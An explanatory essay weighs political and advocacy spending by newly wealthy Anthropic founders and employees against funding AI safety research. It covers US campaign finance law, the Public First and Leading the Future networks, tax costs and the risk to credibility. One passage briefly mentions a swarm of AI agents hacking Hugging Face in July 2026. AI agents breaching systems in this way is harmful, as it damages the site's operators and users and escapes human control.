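# Political and advocacy spending as a use for large sums of AI safety money

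## Who has the money, and what US law lets them do with it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Until recently, a few philanthropists paid for most of this work, and they mainly funded research. The wealthiest people with a declared interest in AI safety are now the founders and staff of AI companies, above all Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. Some of them, and some of their advisers, want to spend part of the money on politics by lobbying legislators, backing candidates, paying for ballot measures and persuading the public.

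The proposal starts from the gap between what AI safety funders grant now and what new donors could give. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, granted a little over $140 million for technical safety research in 2025, with three grant investigators vetting applications. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged about 800 times that amount to charity. They have not said how much will go to AI safety, but one per cent would be about eight times Coefficient Giving's technical grants for the year. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects at Renaissance Philanthropy, says in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard."

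### Pledges and payments

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, estimated that the company's 5,300 employees held $232 billion at that price, or about $44 million each. The mean is a poor guide to the typical employee's wealth because at least 400 early hires hold $100 million or more. Each co-founder has about $19.9 billion.

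These are paper values. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on the last private share price in October, and a month later the same pledge was worth $112 billion. Each co-founder holds about 240 million shares, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the value of the combined pledge by about $1.3 billion, and the price swung by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

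| Source | Approximate value | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | Pledge, revocable, with no dates or recipients |
| Employees' pledged shares | $23 billion at $95 a share | Pledge; most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match on those shares | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' gifts |
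| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | Shares already in the fund; no timetable for paying out |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Given |

The figures in the table come from Canelakes. In its filing before the share sale, Anthropic describes the co-founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Apart from the shares in the fund, the largest sum Canelakes reports as given, rather than committed or pledged, is the $40 million to Public First Action, a political organisation. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, thinks the new donors may move faster than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

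The share sale took place two weeks after the 2026 midterm campaigns ended, so none of the proceeds could have paid for them, but most will become available during 2027, in time for the 2028 elections. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and Fore reports that another 35% becomes eligible after the company publishes its 2026 earnings. Most of the remaining restrictions last up to 180 days, and the founders' last up to a year, with some early release. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, is also moving towards a public listing, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), so a second group of newly rich employees may follow.

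### The legal routes

Suppose an employee who is a US citizen has sold shares, paid the tax and set aside $10 million to make AI safer. They can legally spend it in five ways. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) enforces the tax rules on charities, private foundations and social-welfare nonprofits, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the rules on money in federal elections.

| Route | Who may give | Cap on the donor | What the public learns | What the law forbids |
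|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, a 501(c)(3) | Anyone | None | Usually not the donor's name | All election campaigning; lobbying above a set limit |
| Private foundation, also a 501(c)(3) | Anyone; usually one family or company | None | Its donors and its grants | All election campaigning and, in effect, lobbying |
| Social-welfare nonprofit, a 501(c)(4) | Anyone, though not everyone's money may go to elections | None | Usually not the donor's name | Making election work its primary activity |
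| Hard money, given directly to a candidate or party | US citizens and permanent residents | $3,500 per candidate per election | Name, employer and amount once gifts pass $200 | Company money; gifts in another person's name |
| Super PAC | Citizens, permanent residents, most companies, unions and nonprofits | None | Name, employer and amount once gifts pass $200 | Gifts to candidates; coordination with them |

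**A public charity** can use very little of the $10 million for politics. Tax law bars it from supporting or opposing any candidate. It may lobby, and most charities that lobby seriously opt for a spending limit set on a sliding scale: 20% of the first $500,000 of annual spending, falling by steps to 5% of everything above $1.5 million, up to $1 million a year. A charity whose entire budget for one year was the $10 million could spend $650,000 of it on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $162,500, could go to urging the public to contact legislators. Lobbying includes attempts to influence legislation and ballot measures, but not policy research or comments to an agency on a proposed regulation. A think tank can spend the whole $10 million on AI policy and stay well below the limit, as long as it mostly avoids telling legislators how to vote.

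The same restrictions apply to money in a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Anthropic has arrangements with providers of such funds. Once employees have put shares into one, the money can no longer go to a candidate or a super PAC, and it can go to a 501(c)(4) only for charitable work supervised by the charity that holds the account. If donors keep their pledges, much of the wealth reported in the press can't be spent on elections, and political money has to come from what they have not pledged. For the co-founders, that is the remaining fifth of their shares, about $28 billion at the $83 price, plus any pledged shares they decide not to give.

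**A private foundation** faces even stricter limits. The IRS levies a 20% tax on whatever a foundation spends on lobbying or on a candidate, and a further 100% if the foundation does not correct the violation. A foundation may give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying. A foundation must also pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, so one endowed with $10 million has to distribute only about $500,000 annually. Much of the older money in AI safety is in private foundations, which is one reason political groups look to individuals for funding.

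**A 501(c)(4)** can spend all $10 million on lobbying in Washington and the states, or on advertisements about bills. The donor gets no tax deduction, which matters when comparing political gifts with research grants. The organisation may also do election work, but not as its primary activity. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that this is usually interpreted to mean less than half of spending, so an organisation with no other income could spend just under $5 million of the gift on campaigns.

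The line between election and issue advertisements is blurred. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer points out that such an advertisement does not necessarily count as political activity under the tax rules, because it doesn't tell anyone how to vote. The organisation ordinarily doesn't have to name its donors unless they gave to pay for election spending. If it passes money to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the organisation's name. Such arrangements are the main source of what critics call dark money.

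**Hard money** is the route with a real limit on what a donor can give. For the 2025–26 cycle, the FEC lets a donor give each candidate $3,500 per election, or $7,000 across the primary and the general election. Since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling, a donor can give to any number of candidates, but giving the maximum to one candidate in each of the 435 House races would still total only about $3 million. A donor can also give each national party committee $44,300 per year, plus larger sums for conventions, buildings and legal costs. The FEC will adjust these figures for inflation early in 2027. State races have their own rules.

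On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that parties may spend without limit on behalf of their candidates, even when party and candidate plan the spending together (Roll Call, *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits*, 2026). The caps on what individuals may give to a party were not part of the case and remain in force (Winger, *U.S. Supreme Court Expands the Ability of Political Parties to Spend*, 2026). Greenwood (2026), in *What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties*, expects that most political spending could shift from super PACs to party committees. The ruling changes less for a single donor with $10 million, because parties still cannot accept a donation that large.

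**A super PAC** can accept the whole $10 million and spend it on advertisements that tell people to vote for or against someone by name. Two court decisions in 2010, the Supreme Court's in *Citizens United* and an appeals court's in *SpeechNow*, opened the way for these committees, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. The super PAC must report the donor's name, employer and gift to the FEC, which publishes them. The donor could also buy the advertisements personally, as an independent expenditure.

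### The bans on foreign nationals and on coordination

Many employees of frontier AI companies are foreign nationals, whom federal law bars from giving or spending money in any federal, state or local election. The ban covers anyone who is not a US citizen, US national or lawful permanent resident, so it applies to a researcher on a temporary work visa however long they have lived and paid tax in the country. In 2011 a federal court upheld the ban in a challenge by a lawyer and a doctor working in New York on temporary visas, and the Supreme Court affirmed without writing an opinion.

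The court stressed that foreign nationals may still spend money on issues. A foreign employee with $10 million may therefore fund research, lobbying by a 501(c)(4), or its advertisements about a bill. They may also volunteer for a campaign, but may not help decide how a company, nonprofit or political committee spends its election money. The federal ban does not cover ballot measures, but several states prohibit foreign spending on them.

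Coordination is harder to define. Under the FEC's test, an advertisement is coordinated if an outside group pays for it, its content bears on the election, and the campaign asked for it, took part in decisions about it, or told the group its plans, whether in conversation or through a shared contractor. The FEC treats the cost as a gift to the candidate, which is subject to the ordinary cap if an individual paid and illegal if a super PAC did. Our donor may give a candidate $7,000 and a super PAC $10 million in the same week, but the super PAC cannot ask the candidate which advertisements would help.

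Despite the ban on coordination, campaigns can post their preferred messages on public web pages for outside groups to read, and in 2024 the FEC allowed outside groups to plan door-to-door canvassing with a campaign. The ban still puts super PACs at a disadvantage, because they buy their own polling and guess what the candidate needs, while a campaign can spend hard money directly on staff or whatever else it is short of.

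### The two networks and Anthropic's $40 million

Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 elections. Public First, which favours binding safeguards, consists of the 501(c)(4) Public First Action and three super PACs: Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; and a bipartisan one also called Public First. The network had raised more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift in July, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

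Leading the Future favours light regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By April it claimed to have raised $125 million, and late in the campaign it still reported $34 million in cash, according to an analysis of FEC records by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

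Anthropic is partly responsible for some confusion about its role in this. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action. It listed policies it wanted the group to pursue, including transparency rules for AI developers, export controls on chips, and opposition to preemption (a federal law that overrides state laws) unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The announcement did not mention any restriction, and much of the press assumed that the money would pay for campaign advertisements.

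In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer, a news site on AI policy, that the company had barred the use of its gift to influence federal elections. Anthropic disclosed this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions. On 21 July Anthropic (2026) gave a second $20 million, for a total of $40 million, and set out the restriction in its own words for the first time. It wrote that neither gift can be used to influence the election of any candidate "for federal, state, or local office", whereas the April statement covered only federal elections.

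Transformer concluded in April that the network might be a "paper tiger", with a rich sponsor whose money could not be used where it was most needed. Later fundraising makes that look too pessimistic. If Public First Action had raised more than $80 million when Anthropic had given $20 million, over $60 million came from others. The tax rule also helps the group, because a 501(c)(4) may spend roughly as much on elections as it spends on everything else. Spending $40 million on lobbying and public education therefore allows nearly $40 million of election work, provided other donors pay for it. Anthropic's money can cover salaries and issue advertisements that those donors would otherwise have to fund.

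The restriction does affect how to read industry totals. The Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, puts gifts from AI developers and their leading figures at over $180 million and describes them as an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates. It lists Anthropic among the donors. That description fits the donors to Leading the Future well enough, but not the $40 million.

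### What employees have given

The restriction on the company does not apply to its employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First, a super PAC that supports AI regulation, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Press counts of other employees' donations to Public First range from $1.26 million to $2.2 million. The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, found $2,149,900 from four people in the FEC's records (*Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions*, 2026). The exact total is uncertain, but a handful of people gave nearly all of it.

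Hard money comes from more people, in smaller amounts. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees to federal campaigns by the end of March 2026, worth more than $880,000. The average donor gave over $12,500 in total, which implies about 70 donors. Two state legislators running for Congress received the most. Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, got $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass a similar law in California, got more than $110,000. OpenAI employees gave over $300,000. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that the largest donors among them supported Bores, while the company's president wanted him to lose.

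Some of the giving doesn't follow this pattern. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz 2026). *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale 2026) traced more than $64,000 from Anthropic employees to candidates and committees in Massachusetts, whose legislature was considering AI safety rules. Federal records don't show this money or the Blackburn gift because they leave out races for state office.

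Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that candidates want their own campaigns fully funded before they look to a super PAC. If he is right, the employees' direct gifts matter more than their size suggests. But these gifts cannot grow in step with the employees' wealth, because the median gift from an Anthropic employee was already $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. A larger total requires more donors or more candidates. Donors who want to spend millions each will have to use a 501(c)(4) or a super PAC.

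## The case for moving money from research into politics

Sophie Kim, a Stanford student who researches AI governance, published a detailed case for political giving in 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where donors and researchers discuss how to do the most good. She has described it both as a call to stop donating to AI safety research and as a call to donate less to AI safety. In a comment on the same site she urged people to "fight for every marginal dollar that doesn't go to technical safety research." Her argument runs as follows:

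1. Safety research protects people only if AI companies use it, and a company may refuse when a technique slows it down or cuts into its profits.
2. A law can oblige every leading company to use it. Regulation can also slow the race between companies, which gives researchers more time.
3. Research already has far more money than lobbying, so the next dollar achieves less there.
4. The largest funders cannot easily correct the imbalance, because tax law restricts them or they fear for their reputations.
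5. Individual donors can pay for lobbying, so they should, even though they lose the tax deduction.

Companies can ignore research, but legislators can only require safety measures that somebody has already invented, and regulators need tests that show whether a company has complied. Research and lobbying make each other more useful, so the case for moving money from one to the other depends largely on which is shorter of money and people.

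In 2025 the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated that US AI governance had the equivalent of about 202 full-time researchers and 56 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1, excluding people who work on technical safety. He thinks advocates should outnumber researchers, because governance research changes nothing until someone takes it to a legislator. He argues that a crew of a thousand builders should hire a surveyor, but a crew of two would do better with another carpenter. His own organisation was about to close for lack of money, so he had a stake in the answer, and his count doesn't show whether another advocate would persuade anyone.

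### Is political work short of money?

Kim compares research and training grants of $25 million to $40 million with the $310,000 that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), spent on lobbying in 2025. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, received nearly $40 million, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, received $25.6 million. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, raised more than $30 million from several funders. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*.

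The comparison exaggerates the gap. A grant can cover several years of an organisation's whole budget, while the $310,000 is one year's spending on one activity. Two of the four recipients mainly train people, and some of those people go into policy. Kim herself researches AI policy at MATS.

Kim also undercounted policy grants. She found only three among the 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but a commenter named five more recipients of over $1 million each, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security. Kim conceded that searching the database for the word "policy" had been a poor method. She added that, as far as she knew, all five were 501(c)(3) organisations, which can do little lobbying.

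Tristan Williams, who worked at the Center for AI Policy, made a broader estimate in 2025. His best guess was that direct advocacy received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the roughly $800 million spent on AI safety. He thought the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, because funders don't publish every grant and individual donors publish almost none.

Even then, some groups needed money more than others. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?*, Eevee (2025) used a list by Williams to ask which groups needed it most. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode had all received large grants, while the AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund were still looking for funding.

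The 2025 figures are now badly out of date. Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, four times Williams's estimate for all direct advocacy in a year. Its organisers told Axios that donors were reacting against the super PACs that had attacked supporters of AI regulation. Political work as a whole is therefore no longer neglected, though small lobbying groups outside Public First Action's network may still be.

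In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. He objected to Kim's use of tax status to separate advocacy from research, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Palisade and PauseAI all campaign on AI risk as 501(c)(3) organisations. He thinks most such groups are short of money too. Kim accepted this point but maintained that "the funding gap is sharpest at the c3/c4 boundary" (between 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) nonprofits).

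If Dickens is right, large funders could legally support these charities but mostly choose not to, so tax law explains less of the shortage than Kim supposes. Those funders could change their minds, and individual donors would then lose much of their advantage.

### Why large funders hold back

In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety came from Good Ventures, a private foundation built on Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. The tax rules that keep private foundations out of lobbying and elections therefore affect a large part of the field's money. Coefficient Giving, which recommends Good Ventures' grants, also avoids some politically charged work that it could legally support. It has estimated that the gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good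 Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. That supports Kim's view that outside donors have an advantage, although the estimate isn't limited to political gifts.

There are exceptions. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported several advocacy groups, including the Center for AI Policy.

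The Center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money, and Williams's account of its closure influenced Eevee and other donors. Its staff had spent two years promoting a licensing system for advanced AI, with independent audits and emergency powers for the government. They held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff and got three offices to accept changes to draft bills. Williams says nobody really knows whether this work reduced the risk from AI.

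Williams only partly blames the funders. He thinks they demand too much of advocacy groups, and that they favour research because they employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. But he also says the Center hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early amid disagreements about its direction. When he began writing, he believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy, but people who knew the funders persuaded him that the Center's own mistakes mattered more than he had thought.

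Funders said they were cautious because a weak group might use up the little time congressional staff have for AI, and because clumsy advocacy might make the issue partisan or lock in a bad law. Williams doubts the first concern, since a staffer who attends one event on AI may become more willing to attend the next. He takes the second more seriously, but thinks AI will become a political issue whether or not safety advocates take part. The closure of one troubled organisation isn't enough to show whether funders' standards were too high.

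### The appeal for "unhobbled donors"

Even if large funders overcame their caution, they might act too late. Some advocates therefore appeal to "unhobbled donors", individuals who give quickly, forgo the tax deduction, put their names to public campaigns and choose recipients themselves instead of pooling their money in a fund. They argue that money given in 2026 could achieve things that money given in 2028 cannot, because politicians are still forming their views on AI and new groups need years to earn legislators' trust. Promising projects often wait three to six months for a large funder's decision. Early gifts can keep such groups running until richer donors are ready to expand them. Employees who cannot yet sell their shares could borrow against their future giving.

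Anthropic's share sale supports part of this argument, since the proceeds arrived too late for the midterms. But the appeal is mainly for small, early gifts to new groups. It is much less useful to someone with $100 million to spend in 2028, because by the same reasoning earlier donors would already have funded many of the best opportunities.

### What a political gift costs the donor

A gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the donor more than an equal gift to a charity, because only the charitable gift earns a tax deduction. Kim gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million who plans to give $1 million in cash to a charity. Under federal rules that took effect in 2026, the donor can't deduct the first $25,000 of the gift, which is 0.5% of income. Each dollar above that saves at most 35 cents of tax, even for someone who pays the top rate of 37%. The donor saves 35% of $975,000, or $341,250,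 so the gift costs $658,750 after tax. Kim suggests giving that amount to a 501(c)(4) instead.

Her sum is correct for federal tax if the donor itemises deductions. A state deduction would lower the cost of the charitable gift further. The political gift is therefore better only if each dollar does at least 1.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the charity. This disadvantage disappears for smaller gifts. An engineer who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 gets no federal deduction, so both kinds of gift cost the same.

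Most of the new donors hold shares rather than cash, which favours charities further. Donors who give a public charity shares they have owned for more than a year pay no capital gains tax and can generally deduct the full market value, up to 30% of income in a year, according to Fidelity's *Donation of long-term appreciated publicly traded securities*. Donors who give shares to a 501(c)(4) also avoid capital gains tax but get no deduction, as *Don’t Sell Stock to Donate* explains. Donors fare worst when they give shares to political campaigns, because the law treats them as having sold the shares and given the cash.

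Suppose the donor's $1 million consists of shares that were once worth almost nothing. Selling them would leave $762,000 after federal taxes of 23.8% on the gain. Giving them to a charity costs the donor that $762,000, less the $341,250 saved through the deduction, which comes to $420,750. For the same personal cost, each recipient would get:

| Recipient | Cash gift that costs the donor $658,750 | Gift from shares that costs the donor $420,750 |
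|---|---|---|
| Public charity | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 501(c)(4) | $658,750 | About $552,000 |
| Super PAC | $658,750 | $420,750 |

For a donor giving shares, a dollar given to a 501(c)(4) has to do about 1.8 times as much good as a dollar given to a charity to be an equally good choice, and a dollar given to a super PAC about 2.4 times as much. A 501(c)(4) may also owe tax on the gain if it sells the shares in a year when it spends money on elections, so donors should ask about this before transferring them.

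Gifts to a 501(c)(4) compare even less favorably when Anthropic has promised to match the shares. At late-November prices, the match was worth about $2.30 for each dollar employees had pledged. If the company would not otherwise give that money away, an unmatched gift of shares to a 501(c)(4) would have to do about six times as much good per dollar.

### The fivefold estimate

In October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman commented on Eevee's post that some opportunities to fund politicians and PACs "seem 5x as impactful as the best c4s" (501(c)(4) organisations). He gave no reasoning, and invited US permanent residents with at least $20,000 to give to contact him privately. He advises donors on AI safety and writes in *SHUT UP AND MULTIPLY* that he used to specialise in US politics. Kim repeated the 5x figure but said she had not verified it.

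Stein-Perlman later published related calculations in *My cost effectiveness unit*, where the unit is a 1% improvement in the expected value of the future for every $5 billion spent. If electing Alex Bores to Congress would improve the future by 0.25%, and another $1 million would raise his chance of winning by six percentage points, that $1 million would buy an expected improvement of 0.015%, making it 75 times as cost-effective as the unit. Similar calculations give a score of 5 for a $50 million AI safety super PAC and 1 for additional money for AI safety nonprofits.

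The super PAC's score of 5 and the nonprofits' score of 1 do not supply the missing reasoning for the fivefold estimate. The nonprofit score covers the whole field, including research, rather than the best 501(c)(4)s. It is also a marginal return, while the super PAC's score is an average over its first $50 million. Stein-Perlman says that average returns are generally 1.5 to 50 times as high as marginal ones. On that range, the next dollar for the super PAC would score between 0.1 and 3.3, so it could do anywhere from a tenth to three times as much good as a dollar for the nonprofits.

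He also warns that some of the inputs are placeholders. He says he cannot publish his estimates of how much various outcomes would improve the future, so outsiders can't check the numbers that matter most. One reader pointed to an experiment in which six experienced researchers put values on pieces of research. They disagreed widely, and their own answers were inconsistent.

The two kinds of gift are also less distinct than the estimate implies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that Public First Action passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, so a gift to a 501(c)(4) may still pay for election advertisements.

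In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, published the day Bores announced his campaign, Eric Neyman called the campaign one of the best donation opportunities he had ever encountered. He also warned that political gifts are public and may affect the donor's career, which weakens Kim's claim that individuals are free of the reputational worries that hold back large funders. Stein-Perlman (2025), introducing another writer's *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, thinks the good done by a large gift outweighs the personal downsides for almost everyone. He makes an exception for people who might work in a Republican administration, and advises them to think before they give to Democrats.

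## The case for spending cautiously, or not at all

A political gift can hurt the donor's career. Other critics worry that such gifts could harm AI safety as a whole, or American democracy. Some of these critics still want donors to spend on politics, but differently, while others want to keep private fortunes out of elections, no matter who gives the money.

### One coalition or many

In *The Flood* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the AI safety field isn't ready to spend large sums on American politics. Only a few organisations in Washington have experienced political staff, a reputable super PAC and contacts in Congress, and most of them follow the same strategy. He thinks the money could do a lot of good if donors spread it over many independent groups with different politics. He wants it to help the 2028 presidential candidates find something sensible to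 say about AI safety, and to help a divided Congress act.

These groups expect public concern about AI to keep growing, so they block federal bills they consider weak and wait for better terms. They have also joined labour unions, child safety groups and populists of the left and right in a very broad alliance against preemption. Leicht calls both choices reasonable. But most of those allies would never give up state laws in return for federal rules on the most advanced models, so the safety groups can't easily offer that deal. When two members of Congress proposed a similar one, a group connected to the Public First network ran advertisements against one of them. Leicht fears that other politicians who care about safety, but disagree with the coalition on copyright or jobs, will keep quiet.

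Donors disagree with each other too. Some want AI companies to keep their strongest models in-house, while others think gradual public release is the only safe course. Some would nationalise the companies. Donors also differ in their party politics, and some are Republicans. There are so few groups to choose from that many donors would have to fund their second or third choice.

Leicht also thinks concentrated spending is easy to oppose. If a few organisations with similar backers handle most of the money, opponents can raise funds against them and run advertisements about them. Opponents don't need to match the spending, because publicity about rich outsiders partly offsets it. The two big networks are also competing to shape beliefs about whether supporting AI regulation hurts politicians in elections. When one network endorses a candidate, the other has a reason to defeat that candidate,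 so both tend to spend in the same districts. This makes advertising more expensive and leads cautious candidates to avoid the subject. According to Leicht, congressional leaders have been encouraging members to take no position on AI.

He argues that this kind of attack would stop working if the money came through groups with little in common. A security hawk, a pro-business moderate and a left-wing populist could each hear the case for AI safety from people they already trust. And if every camp had accepted some of the money, nobody would gain by leading a backlash against the spending.

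Leicht expects money to do much more to make politicians care about AI safety than to get them elected. To make them care, a group needs a message that suits their voters and enough support that the politicians stick to the message when industry spends against them. One well-funded group can do this with a presidential candidate and a handful of legislators. Getting those politicians elected is far harder, and Leicht thinks extra money soon stops helping. He cites a New York primary in which $19 million failed to win the nomination for a prominent supporter of AI safety. He would therefore try to make politicians everywhere care before paying for expensive election fights.

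If Leicht is right, how much money political work can use depends more on the number of credible groups than on donors' wealth. New groups take time to build because they need a record in Washington, senior staff with good reputations, and messages tested on voters. The best political operatives also won't take tactical orders from a funder. Leicht asks future donors to announce now what they would pay for later, and asks established philanthropies to start the groups in the meantime. His advice resembles the appeal to "unhobbled donors" and has the same drawback for people whose money comes later.

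The best reply to Leicht's argument, which he sets out himself and says deserves to be taken seriously, is that Democrats will drive technology regulation, and no Democrat can win an election or build a majority against organised labour, child safety groups, the industry and public opinion. On this view, AI safety donors should join the existing coalition or spend their money on something else. A single organisation can also put everything into the race or committee that matters most, while a dozen independent ones may fight each other. Leicht accepts that his plan would cause such fights, but he prefers them to unity behind a policy that may turn out to be wrong.

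His main answer is that the reply assumes extra money wins contested races. The safety groups predicted that Leading the Future would fail because voters' views count for more than money once an issue becomes prominent, and that reasoning applies equally to their own spending.

The November elections, held after Leicht wrote, only partly support his argument. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes two camps that spent in favour of regulation. One is the Public First network. The other consists of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. The field had therefore become less concentrated than Leicht described, but mainly by adding groups on the left. On the opposing side, Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, when Leicht would have expected the opposition to grow, as Hashim and Irwin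 (2026) noted three weeks before the vote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, according to Gage. This gives some support to the case for a single, Democratic-leaning coalition. But Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that year, so the network's choice of candidates may have had little to do with the results. Most bills also still need 60 votes in the Senate, so someone has to persuade some Republicans to vote for them.

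### Putting credibility first

AI policy depends on facts that few people can check, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether a safeguard works. Legislators, regulators and rival companies will trust a test result only if they think the tester would have reported the opposite just as readily. A research body that helps to elect candidates gives every company it criticises an excuse to dismiss its findings. Once it looks partisan, its reputation may take much longer to recover than the two years donors wait to try again after losing an election, because it has no simple way to prove its neutrality. Donors who accept this argument would fund research and testing, and either leave elections to others or keep their election spending well apart from that work.

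Among the large funders, Coefficient Giving comes closest to this position, although its leaders describe a preference for expertise rather than a case against political spending. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), that philanthropy could build technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", and that regulators could later hire the people it had supported. Caleb Watney, who took charge of the organisation's US AI policy work in July, describes the job in *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) as keeping "well-vetted ideas on the shelf", with thoughtful people available to debate them.

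The interview includes an example of why such trust matters. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, and OpenAI asked Redwood Research to help analyse the breach. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood get started and still funds it. Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but many people associate it with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. OpenAI might have chosen someone else if Redwood's main funder had spent that summer trying to defeat candidates OpenAI's president was helping to elect.

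Berger also claims that expertise has already changed policy. In 2024 he wrote that policymakers would have been slower to respond to chatbots such as ChatGPT without his organisation's AI grantees, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. He was judging his own organisation's grants, and the claim is hard to test.

Coefficient Giving's employees have given $166,570 to the campaigns of Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, both Democrats, according to Transformer's *Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving*. One of the donors, Luke Muehlhauser, ran the US AI policy grants before Watney. The gifts were personal, but the public record lists each donor's employer, so a critic can hold them against the organisation.

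Such gifts may also limit who can advise a future government. Filan (2025) warned in *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates* that even small gifts from several elections ago can count against someone who wants a government job. Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, broadly agreed in a comment, but suggested a much higher threshold for people pursuing careers in policy. The reason, according to the essay that Stein-Perlman introduced, is that a new administration has to sort through many applicants quickly and treats a gift to the other party as a sign of disloyalty, even if the donor cared only about AI. If most AI safety experts give to Democrats, a Republican administration may be willing to hire few of them.

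Staying out of elections doesn't guarantee trust, however. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, cited funding sources as a reason to question organisations that warn about AI. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality*, an article on the supposed neutrality of groups involved in election safeguards, mentions Coefficient Giving's grants. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, calls itself independent, but Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. Whatever Coefficient Giving does in politics will affect how people see Epoch AI. This gives a large research funder a strong reason to stay out of elections, but the reason is much weaker for an individual who has never paid for research.

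### The objection to private money, whoever gives it

The Campaign Legal Center objects to the way AI donors seek influence, whatever their goals. It argues that a tiny group of companies, executives and investors is using its wealth to dominate the debate over its own regulation, as the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries did before, which makes ordinary voters' views count for less. It wants fuller disclosure, stricter enforcement of the rules on coordination and, ultimately, to overturn the law that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. Move to Amend, another critic of corporate political spending, says in *The New Political Kingmakers* that the problem is "not about one industry or party".

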